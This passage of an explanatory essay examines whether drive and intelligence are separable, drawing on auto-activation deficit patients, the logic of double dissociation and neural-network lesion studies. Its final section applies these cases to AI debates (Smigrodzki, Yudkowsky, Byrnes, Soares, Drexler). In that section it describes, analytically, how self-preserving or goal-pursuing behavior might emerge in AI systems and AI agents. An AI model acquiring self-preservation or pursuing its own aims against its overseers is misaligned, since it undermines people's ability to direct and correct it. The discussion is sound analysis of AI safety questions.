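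Even if the result holds, the method does not measure activity in the patients' own brains. Darby and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Damage elsewhere might disturb an intact anterior cingulate, or initiative might depend on the whole network rather than on any single region. The second explanation would fit Arnts and colleagues' idea of a circuit that can fail at any point.

### Does every disorder produce the same map?

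Lesion network mapping has since drawn a more serious criticism. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) reexamined data from multiple studies and found that the networks for conditions as different as addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy look very similar. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the map for any condition will eventually converge on nearly the same pattern, according to The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*.

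As a simplified example, suppose region A is connected to 80% of the brain and region B to 20%. If a disease has nothing to do with either region and causes damage at random, A will still appear in about 80% of patients' maps and B in about 20%. Another disease with scattered damage will give the same result, so both diseases will seem to involve A. Researchers call well-connected regions like A *hubs*.

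Darby and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that comparison groups remove a hub's advantage, since it would appear just as often in the maps of patients with other symptoms. They also noted that their site in the precuneus has relatively few connections, and that earlier studies had linked visual hallucinations to a visual area that is not a hub. The psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, told The Transmitter that he had once worried about the similar maps but became convinced the results were real. Other defenders think some similarity is informative, because real symptoms may follow the brain's main networks, but they also want stricter comparisons with chance.

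These replies are reasonable, but the count of 28 out of 28 is still weak evidence, because any hub might achieve it. The different locations for akinetic mutism and alien limb are stronger evidence, since a method that returned the same map every time should have led to the same place for both. Still, the link between the anterior cingulate and initiative would be fairly well supported without this method. Lesion network mapping adds the claim that damage to the pallidum or thalamus has its effect through the cingulate, which remains in doubt.

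### Motivation after a stroke

A more direct approach is to compare the damage in patients with and without a symptom. Krick, Koob and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression*, did this with 200 people who had just had their first stroke. About eight days after the stroke, clinicians interviewed them about symptoms of depression. The motivational score combined two items, one for difficulty starting everyday activities and one for reduced interest and feeling. The researchers then used a statistical model to look for areas where damage was associated with higher scores, adjusting for the size and severity of the stroke, age and sex.

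Higher motivational scores were associated with damage to the right orbital and dorsolateral frontal cortex, putamen and pallidum, and to strips of cortex that process movement and touch. The anterior cingulate was not among these areas, but this is weak evidence against a role for it, because few patients had damage there and the model included only locations damaged in at least five people. Patients also had to be able to answer the interviewer, which would exclude anyone with akinetic mutism. The average motivational score was only about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, so the study concerns mild problems.

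Strokes in the artery that supplies the medial frontal lobe have the opposite limitation. When everyone has a stroke in the same artery, the damage behind almost any symptom will seem to center on the same place. In *Supplementary Motor Complex and Disturbed Motor Control*, the damage in patients who made few self-started movements was centered in the rear part of the anterior cingulate, about 16 millimeters from the point that Darby and colleagues identified. But the damage in patients who needlessly repeated movements was centered only about 2 millimeters from that same part of the cingulate, so the apparent agreement with Darby and colleagues may just reflect which artery was blocked.

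### Do drive and reasoning use the same regions?

The surgical cases, the stimulation reports and Darby's maps all implicate the anterior cingulate and its connections. Krick's map implicates the pallidum, which was also damaged in KD and many of Laplane's patients. These results fit a circuit linking the medial frontal cortex with the basal ganglia better than they fit a single center for drive.

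This circuit seems to overlap with regions important for fluid intelligence in at least two places. One is the right lateral frontal cortex. Krick and colleagues linked damage there to both motivational symptoms and poor concentration, and Cipolotti's group found that damage there reduced scores on Raven's puzzles the most. Levy and Dubois would expect an overlap here, since they attribute cognitive apathy to this area. The other is the medial frontal wall. Most descriptions of Duncan's multiple-demand network include an area next to the anterior cingulate, and often part of the cingulate itself. Dadario and Sughrue reviewed damage to several large-scale networks, including one centered on the anterior cingulate and insula, and found that cognitive deficits were the most common symptom.

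The deep structures look more specific to goal pursuit, since KD's IQ was still normal after his strokes. But the maps of fluid intelligence provide little evidence on whether these structures matter for reasoning. Woolgar's patients had damage to the cortex, and Cipolotti's had damage on only one side of the brain, so neither group included people with the small injuries on both sides that typically cause auto-activation deficit.

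Drive and reasoning could also overlap on these maps but depend on separate circuits. Strokes and tumors often destroy several cubic centimeters of tissue, while Lyu and colleagues found that sites a few millimeters apart can have different connections and effects. A single lesion could therefore impair both abilities by damaging neighboring circuits. Briggs and colleagues propose a closer relationship, in which a medial "initiation axis" sets goals and passes them to the multiple-demand network to carry out. If they are right, patients with damage to the initiation axis should still be able to solve problems that someone else sets, while those with damage to the multiple-demand network should be eager to act but poor at working out how. To test this, researchers would have to measure initiative and fluid intelligence in the same patients and map both, ideally before and after surgery. The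 operations described here included no such measurements, and the task closest to a reasoning test was one man's sorting of playing cards by color.

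## What a dissociation after brain damage can prove

LD, the kitchen aide, had an average score on Raven's Matrices but could barely start anything by himself. Neuropsychologists call it a *dissociation* when one ability is impaired and another is spared. Damage to a single system that serves both reasoning and drive could produce this pattern, if drive needs more from that system than a puzzle does. The dissociation therefore doesn't prove that the brain has a separate system for each.

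### Why one pattern of loss is weak evidence

In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies describes how Hans-Lukas Teuber approached this problem in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage leaves touch unaffected, the temporal lobes may be specialized for vision. But touch may also depend on them and withstand more damage. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives a similar example: a person with an injured knee may be able to walk but not run, even though walking also uses the knee.

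The psychologist Karl Lashley had found something similar in rats. They had serious trouble with a complex maze after he destroyed more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%.

An invented example shows how this could apply to drive. Suppose that reasoning and drive both depend on one resource, *r*, which is 1 in a healthy brain. Let A be a person's score on reasoning tests and B the amount they do without prompting:

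A = min(1, 2r)

B = r²

The first formula means that A equals 2r but can't go above 1.

| Resource left (r) | Reasoning score (A) | Self-started activity (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 4% |

A patient with half of the resource left would score perfectly on reasoning but do only a quarter of what he used to do. He would look much like Habib's professor, even though his brain has no separate system for drive.

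This brain can't produce the reverse pattern, in which someone reasons badly but keeps a normal level of drive. A falls below 100% only when *r* is below 0.5, and B is then below 25%. Other formulas give the same result as long as B starts to fall before A and neither score rises when the resource shrinks.

One patient can refute a theory that rules out his pattern of impaired and intact abilities. In the leading model of memory in the 1960s, information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice tested KF, a man with a severe head injury. When they presented two digits, he could recall only the first, but he learned new pairs of words normally, which the model ruled out for someone with such poor short-term memory.

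A single well-tested patient with high intelligence and almost no drive would refute the claim that anyone who can reason well will also pursue goals. This would be true whether reasoning and drive rely on one shared resource or two separate ones. The reverse pattern, poor reasoning with intact drive, becomes important for the stronger claim that drive and reasoning depend on different systems.

### Adding the reverse pattern

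Teuber's solution was to look for a second patient with damage in a different place and the opposite pattern of lost and preserved abilities. The two patients form a *double dissociation*. KF forms one with HM. After surgeons removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes, HM could not store memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits.

In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Shallice pointed out that a pair of patients can look like a double dissociation when they are not one. Suppose task B again depends on a single resource, with B = r, while task A stays at 100% until *r* drops to 0.5 and then falls steeply, so that A = 5r − 1.5. Two patients with different amounts of the resource might score as follows:

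| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| First patient (r = 0.6) | 100% | 60% |
| Second patient (r = 0.35) | 25% | 35% |

One patient may do better on task A than on task B, and another better on B than on A, even though the first outscores the second on both. The second patient may then just have more of the same damage. Shallice therefore recommended checking that the first patient does better than the second on A and that the second does better than the first on B. Two people with reading disorders pass this test. CAV read more abstract words than PW (55% against 13%), and PW read more concrete words than CAV (67% against 36%).

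Shallice's comparison is particularly useful for drive and intelligence because they have no common scale. We have no good way to decide whether an apathy score of 8 out of 12 is worse than a Raven's score of 92, but we can ask which of two patients reasons better and which does more.

Cut-offs can also create false dissociations. If "impaired" means a score below 70, a patient with scores of 71 and 69 has one normal ability and one impaired one, although the two are nearly equal. In *Wanted* (2003), John Crawford and colleagues therefore require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores. Their method also accounts for the error in estimating what is normal from a small group of healthy people.

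### What the damage leaves alone

These comparisons assume that brain damage takes something away without reorganizing the rest. Alfonso Caramazza (1986) called this assumption *transparency* in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*. In Max Coltheart's version, damage can remove or impair a component of the mind but can't add a new one.

The assumption allows patients to use old components in new ways. Habib's professor had no appetite but ate on principle, so he apparently used reasoning to make up for a missing desire. Someone who only counted his meals would have thought his appetite was normal.

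The psychologist Martha Farah, in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), criticized the related assumption that undamaged parts of the brain keep working as they did before. This assumption may not hold for the traveling salesman, whose strokes were in the thalamus but who also had low blood flow in his medial frontal cortex. Such effects make it harder to say where in the brain drive comes from.

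A comparison between two patients also assumes that their minds were organized in the same basic way before the damage. Caramazza accepted this assumption but objected to averaging patients' scores unless their damage was the same in every relevant respect. If ten patients have lost only drive and ten have lost only reasoning, their average scores will show a partial loss of both, which none of the twenty has. The average differences between apathetic and other patients in the dementia studies could likewise hide patients who have lost only one of the two.

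### One process, two processes or shared parts

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner looked for a pattern that no single process could produce. *Beyond Existence*, by Kadlec and van Rooij, restates Dunn and Kirsner's 1988 argument. Suppose scores on two tasks depend on one process, and each score only rises, or only falls, as the process gets stronger. Then the two scores must always move in the same direction or always in opposite directions. In a *reversed association*, they rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. Anyone who observes this must reject either the single process or the assumption about how the scores depend on it.

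When more of the process always helps with both tasks, as in the first example above, a single comparison in which performance is better on one task and worse on the other is enough to show that more than one process is at work. A patient who reasons better than another but does less would provide such a comparison.

Dunn and Kirsner also thought that a reversed association required the two processes to be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. In a slightly altered version, the processes have strengths p₁ and p₂, and p₂ = 1 − p₁², so the second weakens as the first gets stronger. The score on one task is p₁ + p₂, and the score on the other depends only on p₁. When p₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, both scores rise. When it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the first score falls from 1.24 to 1.16 while the second keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though the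 first process determines the second. Drive and reasoning could likewise be two different processes without being independent.

They could also share all of their parts. Suppose that reasoning and drive both require activation, *a*, and working memory, *w*, but in different proportions:

reasoning = w × min(1, 4a)

drive = a × min(1, 4w)

| Damage | Reasoning | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| None (a = 1, w = 1) | 100% | 100% |
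| Moderate loss of activation (a = 0.3) | 100% | 30% |
| Severe loss of activation (a = 0.1) | 40% | 10% |
| Moderate loss of working memory (w = 0.3) | 30% | 100% |

The two patients with moderate damage form a perfect double dissociation, even though each part serves both drive and reasoning. Severe loss of either part would impair both abilities. In real patients, this might look like auto-activation deficit gradually becoming akinetic mutism, with reasoning intact at first and then impossible to demonstrate.

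### Damaging artificial networks

Computer simulations show that such explanations can work. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that pronounced written words through their meanings. One set of connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning from its letters, and a second set, arranged in a loop, refined it. Removing 20% of the first set mainly impaired reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the second mainly impaired reading of concrete words. Yet all of the connections helped process both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the network relied more on the loop to get them right.

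John Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the two sets of connections clearly contributed to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and that the dispute is mainly about whether to call them modules. He also warns that results from small networks can mislead, because losing one unit may have a large effect. When he and Nick Chater used larger networks, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones. But Bullinaria found that general damage to one large network could still produce a strong double dissociation when some items were more regular and others more frequent.

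Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's experiment with a simpler network that had only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions and damaged ten copies of each, for a total of 100 simulated patients. After damage to the connections between letters and meanings, most copies did worse with abstract words, but some did worse with concrete ones. The researchers set no minimum size for the difference, so some of these cases might not meet Crawford's standard.

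Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, regard such cases as the two ends of a bell curve. Random damage to enough copies of one network will produce a few with unusual patterns in each direction. Davies describes a later study in which Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow made 13,720 damaged versions of a network that produced plurals and past tenses, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 of the damaged networks had lost irregular verbs but not regular ones, and one had the opposite pattern.

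### How defenders of the method reply

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not logically prove the existence of separate modules. He argues that no scientific evidence logically proves a theory, and that researchers should look for the best explanation. In 1989 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz similarly called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that."

Bayes' theorem shows how a double dissociation can be valuable without being proof:

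new odds = old odds × (chance of the pattern with two systems / chance with one system)

Suppose we think the odds are 4 to 1 against separate systems before seeing the patients. If the pattern is ten times as likely with two systems as with one, the odds become 10 to 4 in favor.

The chance of finding two patients with opposite patterns depends on how researchers looked for them. If two of Plunkett and Bandelow's damaged networks were picked at random, the chance of opposite patterns would be about 1.3 in a million, but a search of all 13,720 would be certain to find such a pair. Published case reports don't describe a random sample of patients either.

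Auto-activation deficit does not look like a rare accident of this kind, because many patients have damage to the same few structures on both sides of the brain. Teuber required the two patients in a double dissociation to have damage in different places, and Davies argues that knowing where the damage is can strengthen the case for separate systems. But it can't identify the systems. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes how researchers damaged a simple electrical system one part at a time and concluded that double dissociations would typically not reveal its real components.

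### Who reasons badly but keeps going?

To complete a double dissociation with LD or KD, we need someone who reasons poorly but still sets goals, starts on them and persists. The most common candidates are people with Alzheimer's disease who do not have apathy. A man with moderate dementia may well do more than LD did but reason worse, so the pair would pass Shallice's test. Such a pair is strong evidence that the two abilities depend on more than one resource, assuming that more of a single resource would always help with both.

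However, most studies of these patients use short tests that depend heavily on memory and rely on a caregiver's report of apathy, so we can learn little from them about reasoning in particular. Some of the patients' activity may also be old habit. A man who keeps trying to leave for a job he no longer has is persistent, but he may be unable to change the goal or choose a new one.

Patients with frontal damage and low scores on matrix puzzles would be better candidates, since LD took a test of the same kind. Cipolotti's study included many such patients, who showed at least some willingness to do things by taking part, but it did not measure their initiative. A relative could fill in an apathy questionnaire in a few minutes, and a patient with poor matrix scores and a normal apathy rating would be a good match for LD.

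People with intellectual disability are another possible source of evidence, because their reasoning has been limited since childhood. In 2003 Linda Gilmore and colleagues reported that young children with Down syndrome persisted with challenging toys about as long as typically developing children at the same mental level. This suggests that Down syndrome does not remove the desire to master a task. But the comparison children were younger, so the result does not show that the children with Down syndrome were as persistent as is normal for their age.

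Prader-Willi syndrome is a more dramatic example. This genetic disorder usually causes mild intellectual disability and, from childhood on, a hunger that food hardly satisfies. Some people with the syndrome search the trash, hide food or take money to buy it, and families often have to lock the kitchen. People who do this clearly have a strong, lasting goal and can take several steps to reach it. But the goal comes from a single biological need, so it does not show that they have normal drive in the rest of life.

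Evidence about motivation and intellectual disability is also hard to interpret. The diagnosis requires problems with everyday skills as well as low intelligence, so people who have trouble managing their lives are more likely to receive it. The psychologist Edward Zigler argued that repeated failure teaches many people with intellectual disability to expect little from their own efforts and to look to others for guidance. Low initiative could then result from how others have treated a person, even if reasoning and drive are otherwise unrelated.

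### Why excessive drive on medication is a poor match

The gamblers and compulsive shoppers who take dopamine agonists have too much drive, at least for certain rewards. They would complete the double dissociation with KD only if their reasoning were also impaired. Their cases show that drive can increase without intelligence increasing, but not that drive can survive when intelligence is low.

Even if such patients did reason badly, a single process might be responsible. Dunn and Kirsner's argument assumes that more of the process always has the same kind of effect, and dopamine may not work that way. As Cools and colleagues suggested, a dose that helps one part of the striatum may be too large for another. Davies describes a network in which Christopher Kello and colleagues changed only how strongly some units responded to their input. The network did better with new items than with exceptions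 to the usual rules at a low setting, and the opposite at a high setting, so changing one property was enough to produce a double dissociation.

### Three claims about separability

"Drive and intelligence are separable" could mean at least three things: that an adult with brain damage can lose most of one and keep most of the other, that a child can develop one without the other, or that some kind of mind could have one without ever having had the other. The first claim does not imply the other two.

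Even in adults, a good score after brain damage shows only that intellectual abilities can outlast the drive that helped produce them. Habib's professor had spent decades learning before his strokes, and his drive helped build the knowledge his doctors later admired. Raven's puzzles depend less on knowledge, but people still solve them with habits of comparing and checking that they have practiced since childhood.

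Reasoning abilities seem able to last for some time without the drive to pursue goals. LD had an average Raven's score after 15 months of severe inactivity, and the salesman's reasoning improved during a year in which he did almost nothing on his own initiative. We know less about what happens over decades. Learning may also differ from keeping what one has already learned. Palmiter's mice could learn the way to food without dopamine, but only after the researchers gave them caffeine to make them explore.

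### A goal supplied by the examiner

The examiner supplies the goal in a test, so a normal score can show that reasoning survives without self-started activity, but not that it survives without any goal. If the examiner also says "Please go on," this only prompts the patient to continue, whereas a hint about what to look for supplies part of the reasoning. LD's normal score on the California sorting test with explicit cues shows that he could use a rule, but not that he could have discovered it.

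To separate these effects, an examiner could give patients and healthy people two versions of a matrix test. In one, the examiner would explain the task and then stay silent. In the other, the examiner would say "please go on" after every item but give no hints. If the patients did much worse than healthy people in the silent version but equally well in the prompted one, their reasoning would be intact, but they would need prompting to use it. If they did worse in both, they would either have lost some reasoning ability as well or need more than prompting to use it.

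No such test could show intelligence in someone with no drive at all, because the person has to do *something* to produce a score.

### Growing up without one of them

Two abilities can also work separately in an adult even though one was necessary for learning the other. Davies makes this point about reading, where two routes from print to speech may operate independently in adults but depend on each other while a child is learning. Drive and intelligence could be related in the same way. A child who never reached for things, asked questions or tried again after a mistake would miss much of the experience that other children learn from. Brain damage that leaves a 60-year-old professor's reasoning intact might have kept that reasoning from developing if the damage had happened at birth.

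*Commentary on Thomas* warns against uncritically applying the logic of double dissociation to any disorder, including developmental ones. Lancaster University's glossary says that striking dissociations are rare in children, whose impairments also change as they get older. According to the glossary, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop recommends group studies of how impairments come to be associated during development.

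The most relevant cases may be two adults whom Steven Anderson and colleagues described in 1999. Both had damaged their prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. As adults they had normal intelligence on standard tests, but they made no plans for the future and depended on other people's support. Intelligence can therefore develop in someone who never learns to organize their life. But both also lied and stole, which suggests that they had drive and, like EVR, had trouble directing it. Their parents and teachers also set tasks for them throughout childhood, much as an examiner does during a test.

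### Could a mind have one and never have had the other?

A well-tested adult with high intelligence and very little drive after brain damage would prove that the two can occur together. But such patients developed their intelligence during an active life and then used it at someone else's request, so they cannot show that a mind could become intelligent without ever pursuing anything.

Toddlers and rats pursue goals persistently but can't solve Raven's Matrices, so drive does not require a high level of abstract reasoning. It probably does require some intelligence, because an animal that couldn't learn which actions led to food would not pursue food for long.

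Reasoning may also involve a little goal pursuit. To solve a matrix puzzle, a person has to compare the rows, remember what the comparison is for, reject an answer that fits only one row and keep looking. Duncan's experiments suggest that fluid intelligence consists partly of carrying out such steps. If so, a mind has to pursue some goals to reason well, even if they last only a few seconds. It could still lack goals that last longer than the puzzle. LD and Habib's professor were close to this state, since they could work on a question until they had answered it but had little or nothing they wanted to do next.

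## What the cases have been taken to show about artificial intelligence

Rafal Smigrodzki (2005) described auto-activation deficit in *The athymhormic AI*, a March post to the Extropy mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology. He expected the first useful general AI to resemble people with the condition, reasoning well when asked a question but having little drive of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that other designs would outcompete such an AI.

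### Smigrodzki's argument

A week earlier Smigrodzki had written about an AI built as a "pure epistemic engine," a system that works out what is true and does little else. He thought it unlikely to turn against its owners. The patients seemed to him to support this view, and the only reference he gave was the abstract of Habib's review. With the unstated steps filled in, his argument runs as follows:

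1. The human brain has complex circuits devoted to producing motivation and goals.
2. When damage interrupts them, a person loses the motivation even to eat, but has essentially normal intelligence if someone prompts them verbally.
3. Intelligence can therefore work without drive.
4. Engineers who build only the reasoning part will not get drive by accident.
5. They will build a useful system of this kind before they can build one with reliably good goals.

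He concluded that the first useful general AI would probably be at least mildly lacking in drive rather than Friendly, Yudkowsky's word for an AI designed to have benevolent goals.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2005), in *The athymhormic AI*, did not dispute that such patients exist. His objection was that thinking itself depends on goals:

1. A mind has to decide what to think about, where to spend its computing power and which information is worth having.
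2. To decide well, it has to put values on outcomes.
3. A well-designed AI would use the same mechanism for these decisions as for decisions about what to do.
4. An AI whose design let drive fail while thinking continued would therefore think less efficiently.
5. Better designs would beat it, or it would lose the defect as it improved.

He explained the patients' condition by arguing that natural selection gave people a collection of makeshift mechanisms, so brain damage can disable the one for eating and leave the one for thinking intact. He also asked whether it is much wiser to generalize to AI from brain-damaged humans than from normal ones, if generalizing from normal humans is unwise.

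A simple formula shows why he thought that values matter for thinking:

value of an answer = chance that it changes the decision × gain if it does

Suppose an AI manages a warehouse and has time to investigate one question. Checking the roof for leaks has a 10% chance of changing what it does and would then save $5,000, so the answer is worth $500. Comparing brands of packing tape has a 50% chance of changing what it does but would then save only $40, so that answer is worth $20. The AI should check the roof. If it put no value on money or dry stock, it would have no reason to prefer either question, or to choose among the thousands that a real manager faces.

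But the owner can supply the values by telling the AI to keep the stock dry and the costs low. The AI can then rank the questions without having wanted anything beforehand. Yudkowsky's first two premises show that a thinker needs a standard of what matters while it is thinking, but not that the standard has to be its own or last longer than the task.

He seems to have pictured an AI that sets its own direction. In a passage quoted by Smigrodzki (2002), he wrote that a deliberately built feedback loop would focus an AI on a particular problem, and that the AI would control the feedback, not the reverse. Little in his 2005 reply applies to an AI that waits for a question, which is a different kind of system.

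### How the arguments fare against the clinical record

The second premise of Smigrodzki's argument is roughly right for some patients. LD scored average on Raven's Matrices and KD had a normal IQ at a time when both did very little without prompting. But "essentially normal intelligence" is too strong as a general description, because Habib's professor and LD both did badly on sorting tests when they had to find the rules themselves. An AI with the same limits could answer a chemist's questions but might be much less useful for deciding which experiment to run.

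Many patients report having no thoughts when left alone. This mental emptiness is the best clinical evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although neither man mentioned it. If reasoning ran independently of motivation, these patients might spend an afternoon alone planning a novel or replaying old chess games. Instead, their unprompted thinking seems to have stopped along with their unprompted action, as we would expect if both relied on the same mechanism. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because it relies on patients' memories and some patients counted or had other repetitive thoughts.

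The same evidence casts doubt on Yudkowsky's supposition that the patients had lost the goal system for eating but kept the one for thinking. The professor had lost both his appetite and his spontaneous thoughts, but he could still eat on principle and answer questions. Other patients ate when told to and thought when asked to. The damage seems to impair both eating and thinking when patients must start them themselves, but not when others prompt them.

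This division supports part of each man's position. Yudkowsky can point out that a mind without drive does not keep thinking on its own. Smigrodzki can reply that he claimed only normal intelligence under prompting, and that a machine doesn't need to think between questions to be useful. The traveling salesman's case also supports Smigrodzki. Over a year, the salesman's reasoning recovered but his initiative did not, so he could reason when prompted without whatever mechanism he still lacked.

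Yudkowsky suggested that patients may answer well when prompted because most people think by instinct, so their conscious desires hardly affect how they think. If he developed the condition himself, he speculated, he might lose the wish to improve his reasoning, and with it every technique he applied deliberately, but keep whatever had become automatic. People might then notice only a slight decline, to the level of "Eliezer-2004."

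That suggests patients should keep their old habits of thought but stop acquiring better ones. The professor could still do some of his teaching by routine, which fits this prediction. LD's matrix puzzles fit less well because they were new problems, although he may have solved them with long-practiced habits of comparing and checking. A proper test would be to teach patients and healthy people a new reasoning technique and see, some weeks later, who used it without a reminder. None of the patients described here took such a test.

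Yudkowsky's warning about generalizing from patients is his strongest point. A patient can show that one damaged human brain reasons without much drive, but not which kind of AI engineers will build first. The patients also grew up with drive, so they can't show that a mind could become intelligent without it. But if brain damage is a poor guide to AI, that equally weakens the other side's arguments from the patients' mental emptiness.

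No clinical case tests the claim about competition. KD lost his job after his strokes, but employers expect people to start work without being prompted each time, whereas a company can easily arrange for software to be prompted.

### Would a mind without drive learn anything?

Five months after the exchange, Richard Loosemore's *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005) raised the question of how an AI would develop. He assumed that an AI would need an intelligence and an underlying motivational system that determined what the intelligence felt compelled to do. The default motive would be curiosity, without which, he wrote, the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles."

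Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has since developed a much more detailed model of how motivation might train a brain. According to the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and provides the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

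The steering subsystem cannot interpret an idea such as "respected colleague," so Byrnes proposes circuits called *Thought Assessors* to connect such ideas to it. He expects to find most of them in and around the striatum. Each learns to predict one steering signal from whatever the person is thinking. One might predict crying and another goosebumps, and one estimates how rewarding the thought is overall. In Byrnes's model, a thought tends to stay and guide behavior if this estimate is good and gives way to another if it is bad.

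This model combines a premise from each side of the 2005 dispute. Like Smigrodzki, Byrnes thinks motivation has its own specialized circuits. Asterisk cites in support a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if much of the brain's detailed evolved structure were there. But Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that the brain uses value to select thoughts as well as actions. If damage made every thought seem equally unrewarding, none would hold a patient's attention for long, and he might well describe his mind as empty.

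That explanation of emptiness extends the model, and the patients do not test it cleanly, because auto-activation deficit can follow damage to either the striatum, which belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem, or the pallidum, which he counts as contributing to steering. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, also calls it "far from validated in its details."

If Byrnes is right about how brains learn, Smigrodzki's fifth premise is doubtful for any AI built like a brain. Engineers who left out the steering subsystem would get a cortex with nothing to direct its learning, so it would probably never become useful. Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects general AI to have this brain-like design because he does not think large language models will reach general intelligence. If they do, his model has little relevance to AI safety, as Asterisk acknowledges.

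Language models count against Loosemore's claim in its broadest form. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors on text that people have chosen, so the model doesn't have to seek out the text itself. Palmiter's mice, by contrast, needed caffeine before they would explore a maze.

### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that the ability to complete long tasks comes with wanting, which he defined by behavior alone: a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering toward it despite obstacles. The discussion of his argument, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, quotes his claim that to imagine an AI starting to succeed at long tasks without more wanting of this kind is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise."

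His reason is that nobody can fully plan a long task in advance. If a biologist intends to do 10 experiments and each has 3 possible results, a complete plan has to cover 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, sequences of results. It is far easier to run one experiment, think about the result and then choose the next, but anyone who works this way has to return to the same aim after every surprise.

The patients fit Soares's view fairly well. They can answer a question or solve a puzzle, but they rarely finish a long task unless someone keeps prompting them. However, Soares's definition of wanting almost guarantees this result, because under it a patient who stops halfway no longer wants the outcome. Wanting an outcome is also not enough to achieve it. EVR persisted for hours in choosing a restaurant but still could not run his life, and LD needed help with complicated plans even after much of his drive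 had returned.

Paul Christiano, a critic in the discussion, pointed out that a system may be good at identifying which action would best achieve X without wanting X, and might do just as well if asked about Y. If a prompt determines what the system pursues, people can change its aim by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on people being unable to do this. Another objection was that a person could ask for the best next action again after each new development.

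Suppose the salesman is packing a suitcase and his daughter asks what he needs next. He says "shirts" and fetches them, and she asks again. The suitcase gets packed, although he would have stopped after the shirts on his own. The goal persists in both of them together, or mostly in her. One participant in the discussion made the same point about AI. A language model might have no lasting aim, but the model and a program that repeatedly asks it to advance a task could together form a system that pursues one. Whether AI has drive then depends partly on whether we mean the model or the whole system.

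That objection weakens Soares's claim about the model more than his claim about the system. It also leaves open how much the daughter has to do. The salesman contributes only answers if she must notice every obstacle and restate the aim, but most of the persistence is his if one reminder an hour is enough.

### Systems that wait to be asked

In November 2025 a subscriber forwarded Eric Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) to the same mailing list. Drexler reaches a conclusion close to Smigrodzki's without mentioning the patients. He argues from how AI is developed. Evolution keeps organisms that survive and reproduce, so every animal's intelligence developed to keep it alive. Developers keep the settings that perform well on tasks, and they don't select for the system's own survival. By default, he says, this produces *responsive agency*, in which the system applies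 its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

This argument is better than the one from brain damage because it is about AI directly, so Yudkowsky's warning does not apply to it. It also matches what people see when they use a chatbot. Boudry, citing Drexler, writes in *What Does AI Want?* that unless someone asks these systems something, they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time." This recalls Habib's professor, who faced his doctor in silence.

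But Drexler's conclusion concerns only the default, and he lists several ways goal-directed or self-preserving behavior can still develop. A model can learn it from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and get ahead. Developers can also produce it by rewarding a model for results over long interactions, or by designing a system to maintain a goal. Finally, economic pressure can favor systems that act for themselves. Drexler seems to fear this most, and it is close to Yudkowsky's claim about competition. Drexler replies that people can get the same benefits by dividing the work. Some AI systems would propose plans, people would choose among them, and other systems would carry out limited tasks and check the results. His argument about selection does not settle whether companies will accept the slower pace of human decisions, which is an economic question.

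Like the patients, current AI agents typically wait for an instruction and can then do a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But once started, an agent can continue through hundreds of steps on one instruction, whereas the salesman stopped as soon as the encouragement did. Developers train agents to persist by rewarding them for finishing, and the surrounding software keeps prompting the model for the next step.

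An AI that waits for a request could still do serious harm once it receives one. Current agents are also not the pure reasoning engines that Smigrodzki thought would be safe, because their developers train them to act. Yudkowsky expected competition to remove passivity because a passive mind would think badly. The pressure on developers may come more from customers who want long jobs finished without repeated prompting.
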